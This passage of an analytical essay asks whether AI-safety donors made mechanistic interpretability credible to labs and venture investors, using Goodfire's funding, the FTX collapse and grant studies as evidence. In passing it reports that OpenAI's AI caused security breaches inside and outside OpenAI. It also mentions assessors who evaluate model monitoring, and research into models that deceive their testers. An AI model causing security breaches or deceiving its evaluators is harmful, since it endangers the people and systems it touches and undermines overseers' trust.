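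In the other case, DeepMind's change of direction, the team names the people who influenced it. Nanda, Engels and colleagues thank Rohin Shah, a senior safety researcher at DeepMind, for being right about many of the points well before they were. They also list nine others who made similar arguments earlier. These include Marks, as well as Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which depended on safety donors. Others, such as Christopher Potts and Been Kim, came to the subject through academic research or work at Google.

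This is the best evidence that people supported by safety donors affected what a lab did with its interpretability budget. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals had taken a similar position, but DeepMind's team had begun to doubt sparse autoencoders during its experiments in 2024, and it credits individual people, not the call. The outside results that seem to have affected the team most came from another lab, Anthropic. *Towards Monosemanticity* marked the start of the DeepMind team's work on sparse autoencoders, and Anthropic's test of Sonnet 4.5 helped confirm the team's reasons for moving on from them.

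At DeepMind, critics from a donor-funded organisation also helped persuade an already funded team to stop trying to reverse engineer whole models, which is not what the seeding argument would lead us to expect.

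## Why did venture investors back interpretability companies?

Venture investors are a fairer test of the credibility claim than the labs because they started funding interpretability later. Goodfire, the best-known interpretability startup, announced its first funding in August 2024, more than two years after Open Philanthropy's first interpretability awards.

### Goodfire's three rounds

Goodfire sells tools for examining and changing what happens inside an AI model. Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded the company in 2024 and raised money three times in 18 months.

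Goodfire first raised $7 million in a seed round. *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024) names seven investment firms, with Lightspeed Venture Partners as the lead. Menlo Ventures led the $50 million Series A in April 2025, and Anthropic, a leading AI lab, also bought shares (Goodfire, *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*). B Capital led the $150 million Series B in February 2026, which valued the company at $1.25 billion, according to Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*.

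| Round | Led by | Other named investors |
|---|---|---|
| Seed, $7 million, August 2024 | Lightspeed | Menlo Ventures, South Park Commons, Work-Bench, Juniper Ventures, Mythos Ventures, Bluebirds Capital |
| Series A, $50 million, April 2025 | Menlo Ventures | Lightspeed, Anthropic, B Capital, Work-Bench, Wing, South Park Commons, Metaplanet, Halcyon Ventures |
| Series B, $150 million, February 2026 | B Capital | Juniper Ventures, Menlo Ventures, Lightspeed, South Park Commons, Wing, DFJ Growth, Salesforce Ventures, Eric Schmidt |

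The three rounds add up to $207 million. The safety donors' known grants for interpretability research between 2022 and 2024 totaled about $10 million. By April 2025, investors had already put more than five times that amount into one startup.

No later funding round is known, but Goodfire's valuation has probably risen. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, published in November 2026, OpenAI considered buying the company for more than four times its February valuation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times over the summer, while OpenAI's staff were trying to work out how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside OpenAI.

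On 16 November OpenAI also made Goodfire one of its first four embedded assessors, alongside Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says these organisations will independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls them credible partners but thinks the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. An assessor that a lab has considered buying also has a conflict of interest, though OpenAI's protocols for the programme cover disclosing conflicts and cooling-off periods.

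These events happened too late to explain why anyone invested in Goodfire, but they do give the lab-led account a good example of demand that didn't depend on donors. OpenAI turned to interpretability when its staff had to find out why its own AI had caused trouble.

### What the investors said they were buying

Investors rarely publish anything about their reasons for investing except announcements, which promote both the startup and the investor's own judgement. These announcements leave out most of what the two sides discussed in private, such as the price, the competition and the doubts.

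Menlo Ventures' thesis for investing in Goodfire was that AI models will be everywhere and people will not want black boxes governing their lives. Deedy Das, the partner who made the investment, gives this thesis in *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* (2025). Das asked readers whether they would be comfortable in a plane whose autopilot they did not understand. Lightspeed's Nnamdi Iregbulem, quoted by Deng, expected interpretability tools to become a basic part of the software developers use to build AI.

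Work-Bench and B Capital had both heard customers complain that they could not understand their machine learning models. Chesley (2025), in *Announcing Our Investment in Goodfire*, writes that companies and researchers kept telling Work-Bench that models were black boxes, and that engineers assessed them by trial and error. Yanda Erlich of B Capital had been an executive at Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking machine learning experiments. In a press release reprinted by Venture Capital Access Online as *AI Lab Goodfire Raises $150M at $1.25B Valuation* (2026), Erlich recalls thousands of teams that could monitor their models but could not tell why the models behaved as they did.

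These investors all describe a problem that paying customers have, and none mentions a grant, a fellowship or a safety forum. Their reasons are similar to those of Henry, the commenter who thought AI companies would do interpretability because customers don't want a black box. Their silence about philanthropy is only weak evidence against its role, though, because investors promoting a startup have little reason to explain who paid for the field's early years.

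It is also unclear how many customers Goodfire had. None of its three funding announcements gives a revenue figure, so the investors were probably betting on future demand more than on sales.

In *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview with Ho, Sequoia's Roelof Botha raised an objection to that bet. People have made good use of many medicines and machines without understanding the physics or chemistry behind them, so perhaps companies can do the same with AI. Ho conceded much of this. Engineers built bigger steam engines before they had thermodynamics, and those engines started the Industrial Revolution. But some engines exploded, and Ho said they became safer and more reliable once engineers understood the theory. Ho thinks companies can also get very far with AI they don't understand, but can't design it deliberately.

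This argument implies that interpretability is worth most where failures are expensive, as in Ho's examples of AI systems that run a power grid or make large investment decisions. The argument gives less reason to think that a company would pay for interpretability if its chatbot mostly works.

By 2026 Goodfire had two kinds of product to show investors. The first changes a model's behaviour. Goodfire's researchers find the parts of the model that correspond to an unwanted behaviour and act on them during training. The company says this method halved the rate at which one language model made things up.

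The second reason is scientific discovery. The healthcare startup Prima Mente had built a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from small fragments of DNA. According to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026), Goodfire's researchers looked inside the model and found that it relied mainly on the length of the fragments. The scientific literature had no data on whether fragment length could help with diagnosis. An investor can value such a finding without having a view about AI risk.

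However, safety was part of Goodfire's pitch from the start. The company is a public benefit corporation, which means it commits to a public purpose as well as to profit. In the seed announcement, Deng wrote that Goodfire aimed to "mitigate catastrophic risks" by making AI more transparent and easier to control. In the Series B press release, the company still promises safe AI but does not use that phrase, and it gives far more space to product design and biology. It may have adjusted its language for a broader group of investors, or it may have had more results to report.

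### Where Goodfire's credibility came from

Two of Goodfire's three founders came from RippleMatch, a recruiting startup that Ho had co-founded and where Balsam was the founding engineer. Work-Bench, a seed investor in Goodfire, had also invested in RippleMatch and by 2025 had known Ho for over seven years. In Goodfire's earliest days, Ho and a member of Work-Bench's staff sketched out ideas for the company on a whiteboard. South Park Commons, another seed investor, housed the team for months. Investors often back people they have backed before, and Work-Bench's link to Ho did not depend on anyone's worry about AI risk.

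Goodfire's scientific reputation came from McGrath, a former senior research scientist at DeepMind. Deng says McGrath founded DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, while Menlo Ventures says he co-founded it. McGrath also co-wrote a paper on extracting new chess concepts from AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, and teaching them to a grandmaster. Goodfire calls this the first proof that people could learn something new from a model's internals. The work came out of an AI lab, and it is the kind of evidence that Daniel Filan had looked for but not found when reviewing the case for microscope AI.

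Deng's announcement of the seed round doesn't mention anyone from a safety nonprofit. The only outside scientist it quotes in support of the company is Nick Cammarata, who had worked with Chris Olah at OpenAI. So the first investors could see, at least in public, two people from a startup and one from a lab, with a recommendation from Cammarata.

Eight months later, Cammarata and Lee Sharkey had joined the team. Sharkey had worked on sparse autoencoders at the startup Conjecture and then co-founded Apollo Research. In explaining Menlo's decision, Das names McGrath, Sharkey and Cammarata, and credits Sharkey with pioneering the use of sparse autoencoders in language models and with co-founding Apollo.

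Sharkey is the best link between philanthropy and Goodfire's investors. Safety donors fund MATS, which helped Apollo get started, and they supported three of the people who wrote the 2023 sparse autoencoder paper, which Sharkey worked on. An investor cited Sharkey's reputation, which grants had helped build, as one of several reasons for funding an interpretability company. This comes closer to supporting the credibility claim than anything in the labs' records.

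Grants do not account for all of Sharkey's reputation, however. Sharkey and two colleagues at Conjecture published their first report on sparse autoencoders about five months before Apollo's founding, which Apollo Research (2024) dates to May 2023. Conjecture's investors paid for that report. Ho nevertheless told Sequoia's hosts that a group under Sharkey at Apollo had first pioneered the method for language models. Ho also says that Anthropic popularised it with *Towards Monosemanticity* and its successor, which showed that it worked on much larger models. Investors who knew of sparse autoencoders by 2025 had probably heard of them because of Anthropic.

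Menlo also seems to have been investing in a team more than a technique. DeepMind's researchers had become disappointed with sparse autoencoders during 2024, and Goodfire developed a different method, called SPD, in the year of Menlo's investment. According to SiliconANGLE, researchers using SPD remove parts of a model that might be involved in producing a response, one at a time, and rule out a part if the response stays the same without it. Das called Goodfire's staff the best team to solve the problem, and a good team can change its methods. The origins of the people therefore matter more to the seeding argument than the origins of any one idea.

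Cammarata's case suggests that the labs played a role. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's research during the 2026 talks, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. OpenAI had once employed Cammarata to do interpretability, and Altman was now considering a purchase worth billions that would have brought Cammarata back.

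### Which investors cared about AI risk?

Juniper Ventures, one of Goodfire's seed investors, was clearly motivated by AI safety. DNV, which has long set standards for safety-critical industries and later put $2.5 million into Juniper's second fund, says the firm invests only in AI assurance, meaning technologies that keep AI secure, aligned and beneficial. Juniper launched its first fund in 2024, the year of Goodfire's seed round.

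Its partners also belong to the AI safety community. They mentor MATS fellows who want to start companies, and MATS's *Juniper Ventures* gives Goodfire as an example of what such fellows might build. One partner, Griff Bohm, who had started three businesses, says there that he has "turned to investing in AI Safety". Another, Esben Kran, founded the AI safety organisation Apart Research.

Juniper's money is therefore safety-motivated investment. Its partners want AI to go well and expect to make a profit. Goodfire has not published how much Juniper invested, but Juniper was one of seven named firms in a $7 million round that another firm led, so it probably put in less than $1 million. That is similar to the larger university grants for interpretability and a small part of the $207 million. No one has said that Juniper invested first and persuaded the other seed investors to follow.

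Juniper may matter more as an intermediary. Its second fund has invested in Apollo Research, and some of the fund's money comes from DNV, an industrial company that committed it after working with Juniper for about six months. People from the safety movement therefore helped bring in a company that might not have found these startups by itself. But DNV was investing in AI assurance as a whole, and its venture director justified the decision by citing the needs of high-risk industries.

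The motives of the other early backers are harder to establish. Lightspeed and Menlo gave mainly commercial reasons, along with some concern for society. Mythos Ventures and Bluebirds Capital gave no reasons in the seed announcement. Chesley lists Metaplanet and Halcyon Ventures in the Series A, and if they also choose companies for safety reasons, more of the money was safety-motivated. Eric Schmidt invested in the Series B, as he had in Anthropic's first round, and his motives are hard to classify in both cases.

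Anthropic is the most important of the investors with a safety motive, and it was connected to Goodfire before it bought shares directly. Menlo made its seed investment in Goodfire through the Anthology Fund, which it runs with Anthropic. Goodfire was the first company from that fund to raise a full Series A, and Anthropic then invested in it directly, which it had not done with any other company. In the same month as his essay on mechanistic interpretability, Dario Amodei called the field "among the best bets" for making AI systems understandable.

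This endorsement was probably worth more than the shares Anthropic bought. Most venture investors cannot judge whether a method for reading neural networks works, but they can see that a lab with one of the strongest interpretability teams wants to own part of the company. Amodei's praise was not independent, since Anthropic had just invested, but the investment itself still signaled confidence because Anthropic was risking its own money.

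Safety-minded investors such as Jaan Tallinn backed Anthropic in 2021, so their money eventually helped Goodfire. Supporters of the seeding argument could cite this link, but it is too indirect to show much about credibility. By the time Anthropic helped Goodfire, it had raised far more from ordinary investors, and its leaders had chosen interpretability before Goodfire existed.

### Conjecture, Leap Labs and Guide Labs

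Conjecture took venture money in 2022 and spent part of it on interpretability, more than two years before Goodfire's seed round. Open Philanthropy announced its first interpretability awards in April 2022, so results from those grants cannot have persuaded Conjecture's investors. The safety community may have persuaded them, since Conjecture was an AI safety startup and published on the Alignment Forum.

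Open Philanthropy itself later made grants to Conjecture. The funder's list of grants, copied in Longterm Wiki's *Leap Labs — Interpretability Research*, includes $224,000 for a technical programme in AI safety in May 2023 and $223,000 for a cybersecurity bootcamp in June 2025. Neither grant has interpretability in its title, and by August 2023 Conjecture had partly moved away from the subject. Conjecture's history shows that investors would sometimes fund interpretability research before it was fashionable, but that their money did not guarantee the research would continue.

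Leap Labs is the only one of the four companies known to have received a grant specifically for interpretability. Open Philanthropy gave it $230,000, mainly on the recommendation of an outside technical adviser. The money was for "model agnostic" interpretability, meaning methods that work on a model of any design. Many such methods use only a model's inputs and outputs, so the research may not have been strictly mechanistic.

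If the grant came before Leap Labs had investors, it could have worked as the seeding argument describes, by letting a young company produce results that investors could then judge. But Longterm Wiki gives no date for the grant, and it was about 3 per cent the size of Goodfire's seed round. The adviser's role shows that donors also rely on someone else's opinion of who is credible.

Guide Labs has a clearer connection to philanthropy because its co-founder Julius Adebayo received an Open Philanthropy fellowship in 2019. An equal share of that year's fellowship money would have been about $290,000, more than Leap Labs received.

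But Adebayo was already working on interpretability when Open Philanthropy chose him, so the fellowship did not bring him to the subject. He might have finished his doctorate and started a company without it. By 2025 Open Philanthropy was also cautious about designing transparent models from scratch, which is what Guide Labs does, so investors who backed the company then were not following the funder's advice.

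| Company | Links through philanthropy | Links through labs | Links through ordinary startup networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | Sharkey's work with grant-funded researchers and at Apollo | McGrath from DeepMind, Cammarata from OpenAI, Anthropic's investment | Ho and Balsam's work at RippleMatch; Work-Bench; South Park Commons |
| Conjecture | Two grants, both after its 2022 investment | Its sparse autoencoder research started from Anthropic's account of the problem | Venture money in 2022 |
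| Leap Labs | $230,000 grant for interpretability | None known | Unclear |
| Guide Labs | Adebayo's 2019 fellowship | None known | Unclear |

Juniper and any other safety-motivated investors do not appear under philanthropy, because they bought shares.

### Did philanthropy make the field credible to investors?

Safety philanthropy helped Goodfire attract investors a little, and later than the seeding argument would suggest. The seed investors had a founder they or their peers already knew, a scientist from DeepMind, and a fund connected with Anthropic. Investors didn't cite Sharkey's reputation, which was partly built on grants, until the Series A, when it was one of several reasons they gave. Without Sharkey, Menlo could still have pointed to McGrath, Cammarata and Anthropic's approval. The investment is harder to imagine with Sharkey but without anyone from the labs.

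Conjecture gives the argument little support, because its two known grants from Open Philanthropy came after its venture money. Leap Labs and Guide Labs support it better, because Open Philanthropy paid for interpretability research at Leap Labs and supported Adebayo as a doctoral student. But a founder's fellowship or a research grant is only evidence that philanthropy supported the people who started companies. It doesn't show that this support impressed the investors, and none of them has said that it did.

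Grants could also have influenced investors indirectly. Before investing in a technical field, a venture firm usually asks experts whether the science is sound, and by 2024 some of the experts it might ask had trained or done research with money from safety donors. If Lightspeed's partners consulted such people before leading the seed round, philanthropy would have influenced the decision without the announcement showing it. The partners' notes from any such conversations would be better evidence than anything the investors have published.

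## What would have happened without the philanthropy?

The best way to test whether interpretability needed philanthropy is to compare it with similar cases. Only some neighbouring fields received money from safety donors, and one large safety donor collapsed within days in November 2022. Economists and historians have also studied how grants affected other young technologies and sciences.

### Two neighbouring fields

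Agent foundations is the mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner would form beliefs and make decisions. Its researchers hope to learn what would make a very capable AI system safe, whatever its design. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which ran the 2016 workshop on transparency, specialised in the subject for years and relied on donations. Newer donors also funded the subject. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange, gave $200,000 to support a mathematician who would work with the theorist Vanessa Kosoy. It also reported giving $1.5 million for alignment theory at Cornell's mathematics department (FTX Future Fund, 2022).

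Agent foundations had many of the same donors as interpretability, and people discussed it on the same forums long before the circuits work, but companies showed little interest in it. No leading lab has announced a large agent foundations team, and no startup in the subject has raised anything like Goodfire's $207 million. If safety donors could make a subject credible to companies just by backing it, agent foundations should have been among the first to benefit.

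So the donors' support was not sufficient, but it could still have been necessary if interpretability needed both grants and something that agent foundations lacked. The two fields differ greatly. Interpretability researchers study the models that companies sell, and they can check an explanation by changing the model and seeing what happens. Several of them also worked at labs from the start. Agent foundations produces theorems about ideal agents, and these are much less useful to product managers.

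NLP interpretability is a better test of whether the philanthropy was necessary, because it grew without safety donors. In 2023 Yonatan Belinkov told the newcomers that its workshop, BlackboxNLP, had been the largest in language research for several years. Companies paid for some of this work. Among the early studies that Saphra and Wiegreffe cite, one from OpenAI in 2017 found a neuron that tracked whether a product review was positive or negative. Another, from Google in 2019, found that different layers of a language model handled different stages of grammatical analysis, in roughly the order that older language software did. Safety donors partly funded OpenAI at the time, so the Google study is the clearer example of company funding without philanthropy.

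A company would therefore have employed some people to look inside language models without prompting from safety donors, but it is less clear that it would have employed many. The researchers mostly studied language and also published on other subjects, and none of this work led to a startup of Goodfire's size.

Saphra and Wiegreffe also point out that the older field grew as researchers adopted transformers, the design behind today's language models. These models were powerful and puzzling, which would have drawn scientists to them anyway. Mechanistic interpretability benefited from the same boom, so some of its growth would probably have come without grants. The comparison between the two fields is less reliable after 2023, when their communities began to mix.

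The older field never had a lab team trying to reverse engineer whole networks, perhaps because it lacked safety grants or perhaps because it lacked Chris Olah. The second explanation seems more likely, since Google and OpenAI were paying Olah before any safety donor funded such work by name.

### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The Future Fund launched in February 2022 and by mid-June had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. AI accounted for 76 of them, worth $20 million. Most of the AI grants came from "regrantors", people the fund had given their own budgets, and usually supported projects the regrantors knew about through their contacts. When FTX failed that November, some grantees never received the money they had counted on, and others wondered whether to return what they had.

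No interpretability project is on record as having lost money, although losing the fund should have hurt the field if it depended on grants. The fund had published about 110 of its grants by late July, and none of the descriptions mentions interpretability. The closest are $50,000 for a contest to detect hidden behaviour in neural networks, $95,000 to start Apart Research, which later ran interpretability hackathons, and $2 million to Lightcone Infrastructure, partly for running LessWrong. But the fund did not publish every grant, and it kept giving until the autumn, so somebody studying interpretability on a small stipend could easily have lost it without any record.

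The bankruptcy did not undo FTX's largest contribution to the field, its investment in Anthropic, because the company kept the cash.

Open Philanthropy replaced part of the missing money. That same November, it invited applications from Future Fund grantees who had not received their funds or wanted to set them aside for FTX's creditors. It also paused most new commitments to what it called longtermist work, which included AI risk. It promised to honour existing commitments and keep considering urgent requests. Its second grant to David Bau's group dates from the same month.

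Other donors were already active. The Long-Term Future Fund granted MATS $316,000 in June 2022 (Bergal, 2023, *April 2023*). The same fund had supported Marius Hobbhahn with a nine-month stipend for independent research. AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Marius Hobbhahn* credits him with several papers and with founding Apollo Research, which opened six months after FTX failed. So donors could still help start a new employer of interpretability researchers in spring 2023.

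The lost funding was only partly replaced. *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) describes a "sizable funding gap" and says that Open Philanthropy helped some of the affected organisations. Open Philanthropy also raised its standard for new grants, and its spending on catastrophic risks did not grow much in 2023. Berger's report from a year earlier, *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, says that Open Philanthropy's available assets lost almost half their value during 2022. Two of the largest sources of safety money therefore shrank in the same year, which should have made any slowdown easier to see but harder to blame on FTX alone.

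Interpretability research did not visibly slow down. In February 2023, the AI safety podcast AXRP (2023) introduced Neel Nanda as an independent researcher who was about to join DeepMind's language model interpretability team. OpenAI and DeepMind both had active new teams that year, and the number of published papers kept rising. When Nanda spoke to Wiblin in 2025, the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years.

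These are crude measures. Papers published in 2023 often came from research funded in 2022. OpenAI also released ChatGPT in the month of the collapse, and the resulting excitement could have hidden the effects of a modest loss of grants. The episode shows only that interpretability survived the failure of a donor that had given it little direct support, and losing Open Philanthropy would have been a much harder test.

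A researcher could learn more from the episode by comparing people whose Future Fund payments arrived in October with people who were still waiting in November. The date of a payment probably had little to do with the quality of the recipient. If those who missed out were less likely to be doing safety research two years later, that would be good evidence that the grants mattered. Nobody has published such a comparison.

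Berger's account of the collapse also includes a rule that bears on whether the philanthropy was necessary. Open Philanthropy had expected the Future Fund to eventually give away tens of billions of dollars, and after the collapse it cut its forecast of future funding for catastrophic risks by more than half. When Open Philanthropy lacks better data, it assumes that the total value of spending grows with the logarithm of the amount spent. The value of one more dollar is then inversely proportional to that amount, so halving the amount doubles what the next dollar achieves.

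Under this rule, a grant matters most when others are spending little. Labs were also funding interpretability, so their spending belongs in *S*. If donors spend $5 million and labs spend $20 million on similar research, the next dollar from a donor is worth a fifth of what it would be if the labs spent nothing. A grant is therefore worth more under this rule if it funds research that labs neglect than if it extends what they already do.

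### What small grants did for energy startups

The economist Sabrina Howell found an unusually clean way to measure whether a grant helps a company raise venture capital. *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014) studies a US government programme that gives research grants to small firms, using applications to the Department of Energy. The department runs narrow competitions on subjects such as solar-powered desalination. Experts review the proposals, and officials rank the firms without knowing how many will win. A separate office then decides that number. A typical competition has about ten applicants and one or two winners.

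A simple comparison of winners and losers would be misleading, because better firms might win more grants and also attract more investors. Howell compared the firms just above the award line with those just below it, which should be nearly equal in quality. In simplified form, her equation is

later venture funding = *α* + *τW* + *f*(rank) + other factors

where *W* is 1 for a winner and 0 for a loser. The term *f*(rank) allows for the possibility that higher-ranked firms would do better anyway. What remains is *τ*, the jump at the award line, and that is the effect of the grant.

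Howell had data on 7,436 firms from 1983 to 2013, with rankings from 1995 onwards. A first grant of $150,000 raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10 to 19 per cent. More than two thirds of the effect appeared within two years. The grants also raised the share of firms that earned any revenue from 52 to 63 per cent. In a later report for the department, *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (2019), Howell found that winners employed about 19 per cent more people than they would have without the grant.

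So a small early grant can bring in private investors, as the seeding argument supposes. But the fact that a grant came before an investment is weak evidence that it caused the investment. Even in a programme that worked this well, about ten of every 19 winners that raised venture capital would have raised it anyway.

The programme's larger grants did much less. First-round winners could apply for a second grant of $1 million, but Howell found no clear effect of it on venture funding. One reason is that 37 per cent of first-round winners never applied. Many of the most promising firms had already found investors, and the paperwork was no longer worth their time. Similarly, Berger writes in Stanford Social Innovation Review that the first philanthropic dollars into a neglected field can go especially far.

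### A stamp of approval or a working prototype

Howell also asked why the first grants worked. One possibility is certification, in which investors take the award as a sign that experts think highly of the firm. Another is prototyping, in which the firm uses the money to test its technology and investors respond to the result.

Howell could separate these because investors see who won but not how the officials ranked the applicants. An award is informative only if the officials can tell good firms from bad ones. If they can, higher-ranked firms should do better than lower-ranked ones, among both winners and losers. She found no such pattern. An investor who knew this would learn almost nothing about a firm's quality from an award.

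Prototyping remained the most likely explanation, because if the grants had worked simply by making firms richer, the $1 million grant should have done more than the $150,000 one. Oscilla Power, a Seattle company, won a grant in May 2011 to test a device that generates electricity from waves. It raised $1.6 million from venture investors that November, and its chief executive told Howell that the testing had helped but the government's approval had not. Nearly all of the thirty or so venture capitalists she interviewed agreed that the grants did not certify anything.

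The innovation-policy think tank ITIF (2017) says a second reason for the effect is that recipients have passed the programme's peer review. Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, concludes that this certification "likely does not explain" the effect, though she could not rule it out because investors may trust an award more than they should.

The distinction matters because many versions of the credibility claim are about certification, the idea that backing from a respected funder or community made interpretability look serious. If Howell's finding applies here, donors would have influenced companies mostly through the results they paid for. The clearest example is Nanda's 2022 reverse engineering of the network that learned clock arithmetic, which he did while living on grants. In a later review of *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, he writes that its main impact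 was to prove that mechanistic interpretability is possible, though he thinks people often overrate the paper. DeepMind hired him soon afterwards. But the labs had interpretability teams before he did this work, so it can only have encouraged them to continue.

It is hard to say how much of Howell's effect would carry over to interpretability startups. The grants raised the chance of venture funding by 18 percentage points in immature technologies such as solar and wind, and by 7 points in mature ones such as coal and gas. Interpretability was certainly immature, but the grants helped less when venture capital was plentiful, as it was for AI startups when Goodfire and its rivals were raising money. Energy companies also have to build expensive hardware before anyone can see whether it works, whereas Goodfire's founders raised $7 million without needing a grant for a prototype. Howell's method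 also measures only what happens to the firm that wins a grant, so it would miss any benefit to the rest of the field.

Her later research suggests that the form of a grant can matter more than its size. NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy* summarizes her findings on two kinds of US Air Force competition. In closed competitions, officials specified the technology they wanted, and winning had no measurable effect on firms. In open competitions, firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force might need, and winning increased both patents and later venture investment. Open Philanthropy's fellowships, which left students free to choose their subjects, look more like the open competitions, while its 2021 call, with Olah's six conditions, looks more like the closed ones. The comparison is loose, because the Air Force was buying technology and Open Philanthropy was supporting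 science.

### Did the Rockefeller Foundation create molecular biology?

Howell studied firms, but admirers of philanthropy often point to molecular biology as an example of donors creating a whole science. From 1933 to 1951, the Rockefeller Foundation ran a programme in experimental biology under Warren Weaver, a mathematician who wanted physicists and chemists to help study living things. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, Weaver is widely credited with coining the term "molecular biology" in 1938 for work the foundation was already supporting. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rockefeller Foundation Establishes Molecular Biology* credits the foundation with rooting the field "almost singlehandedly", though the Roundtable is an association of donors and so has an interest in this version. A forum post, *A Report on Scientific Branch Creation*, likewise says Weaver "basically created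 the field".

Historians are more divided. In *Minerva* in 1976, Robert Kohler described Weaver as a new kind of figure, a "manager of science" who set policy for research on a national scale without supervising it in detail. On this account, the foundation had considerable influence, because a manager with money can decide which approaches grow.

Pnina Abir-Am challenged the usual story in 1982, arguing that the Rockefeller Foundation sped up the life sciences' turn towards molecules but did not directly help build molecular biology's identity as a discipline. She saw its policy largely as an effort to bring the physical sciences' techniques into biology. Edward Yoxen replied that this transfer of techniques was less central to the programme than she supposed. *Bio-R/evolution in historiographic perspective* lists the foundation's impact among the central topics historians of the subject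 still debate, along with whether the discipline began in the 1930s or after the Second World War. *Internationalism and the History of Molecular Biology* takes a middle position, crediting Rockefeller and Weaver with a vital role in "setting the stage".

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the field. Rockefeller was an early funder of molecular biology if the field began when scientists first applied physics and chemistry to the cell. But if a field requires researchers who share a set of problems and think of themselves as molecular biologists, most of the credit belongs to scientists working after World War II. Claims about the origin of interpretability and claims about its growth differ in much the same way.

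Rockefeller has a far stronger claim than Open Philanthropy to have founded a field. Its programme started five years before the field had a name, its own officer supplied the name, and it had funded research for 20 years by the time Watson and Crick described the structure of DNA in 1953. Open Philanthropy's first call for interpretability research came after *Zoom In*, and Olah supplied the name and the selection criteria. Historians can still doubt that Rockefeller founded molecular biology, so a similar claim for the interpretability grants looks very weak. But Abir-Am's more modest account, in which the funder sped up a change that scientists were already making, fits those grants rather well.

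### Three alternative histories

| What is missing | Timing | Size | Aims | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants to researchers outside the labs | Labs start on the same dates | Far fewer people at universities and nonprofits | Set more by companies, with fewer outside critics | High on the start, moderate on the rest |
| Safety-motivated investment in Anthropic | Work on language models slips by up to about two years | Perhaps smaller for several years | More pressure to help products | Low |
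| The whole safety community | Reverse engineering of language models probably comes years later | Small until companies need it | More debugging and science, less about deception | Moderate on aims, very low on dates |

Safety donors could have supported OpenAI but given nothing for training or to interpretability researchers at universities and nonprofits. In that case, *Zoom In*, the induction heads paper and *Toy Models of Superposition* would almost certainly have appeared at about the same time, because labs paid for them. Goodfire would probably still have raised its first round, since its early backers were relying on a DeepMind scientist and on founders with a record in business.

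The research outside the labs would look very different. Only five of the first 25 people listed on the 2025 survey of open problems by Sharkey and colleagues worked at Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Eleven worked at nonprofits such as Apollo Research, EleutherAI and FAR AI, and four others led a group or company that had an Open Philanthropy grant for interpretability. Some would have found other money, as Bau did when the National Science Foundation supported his project. Others would have taken jobs at labs or studied something else. Surveys of this kind attract outside researchers, so the list overstates their share of the field, but their absence would very likely have made a noticeable difference.

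The research might also have been less open. Howell and four colleagues studied what happened at 22 American universities when federal research money fell. Affected researchers published less, especially basic research, and were twice as likely to appear as inventors on patents, partly because companies replaced the government as funders and kept more control of the results. Without philanthropic grants, companies might likewise have paid for more academic interpretability research and chosen what to publish. But Anthropic regularly publishes its methods, which suggests that the effect would have been smaller here than in many fields.

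**No safety-motivated investment in Anthropic.** This scenario concerns investment rather than grants, but it could change more than the first one. Conjecture and DeepMind both built on Anthropic's papers, and Nanda learned interpretability at Anthropic. If the company had started late or not at all, all of this would have happened differently.

The delay depends on whether the founders could have raised money elsewhere in 2021. If not, they could have raised it after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, when few investors would have turned away the people who had led the work on GPT-3. The likely delay is therefore zero to two years. Olah might meanwhile have stayed at OpenAI and moved to language models there.

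Less patient investors might also have changed the company's aims by pressing for an early product. The founders cared enough about interpretability to resist some of that pressure, but perhaps not all of it.

Without a safety community, and so without its forums, donors and shared worry about AI risk, Olah would probably still have studied neural networks out of curiosity, and Google would still have had reason to hire him. NLP interpretability would have grown much as it did. Language researchers had been using sparse representations since at least 2018, so the idea behind sparse autoencoders was available outside the safety community.

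OpenAI and Anthropic might not exist in anything like their present form, because their founders were motivated partly by fear of what powerful AI could do. Nanda would probably have gone into finance. Without these labs and people, the effort to reverse engineer language models would have started later and attracted fewer researchers. Language models themselves might have developed on a different schedule, so nobody can sensibly say when any of this would have happened.

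The change in aims is easier to predict. Linguists would still have asked what models know about grammar, and companies would have looked for the causes of errors and bias, but very few people would have tried to find out whether a model was deceiving its testers. Saphra and Wiegreffe similarly think that if the alignment community loses interest in interpretability, many researchers might leave, but others would carry on out of curiosity and a belief that people should understand their tools.

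Companies would eventually have needed the research anyway, as OpenAI did after its security breaches in 2026. Without a safety movement, they would probably have found fewer people who could do it, with less practice on large models.
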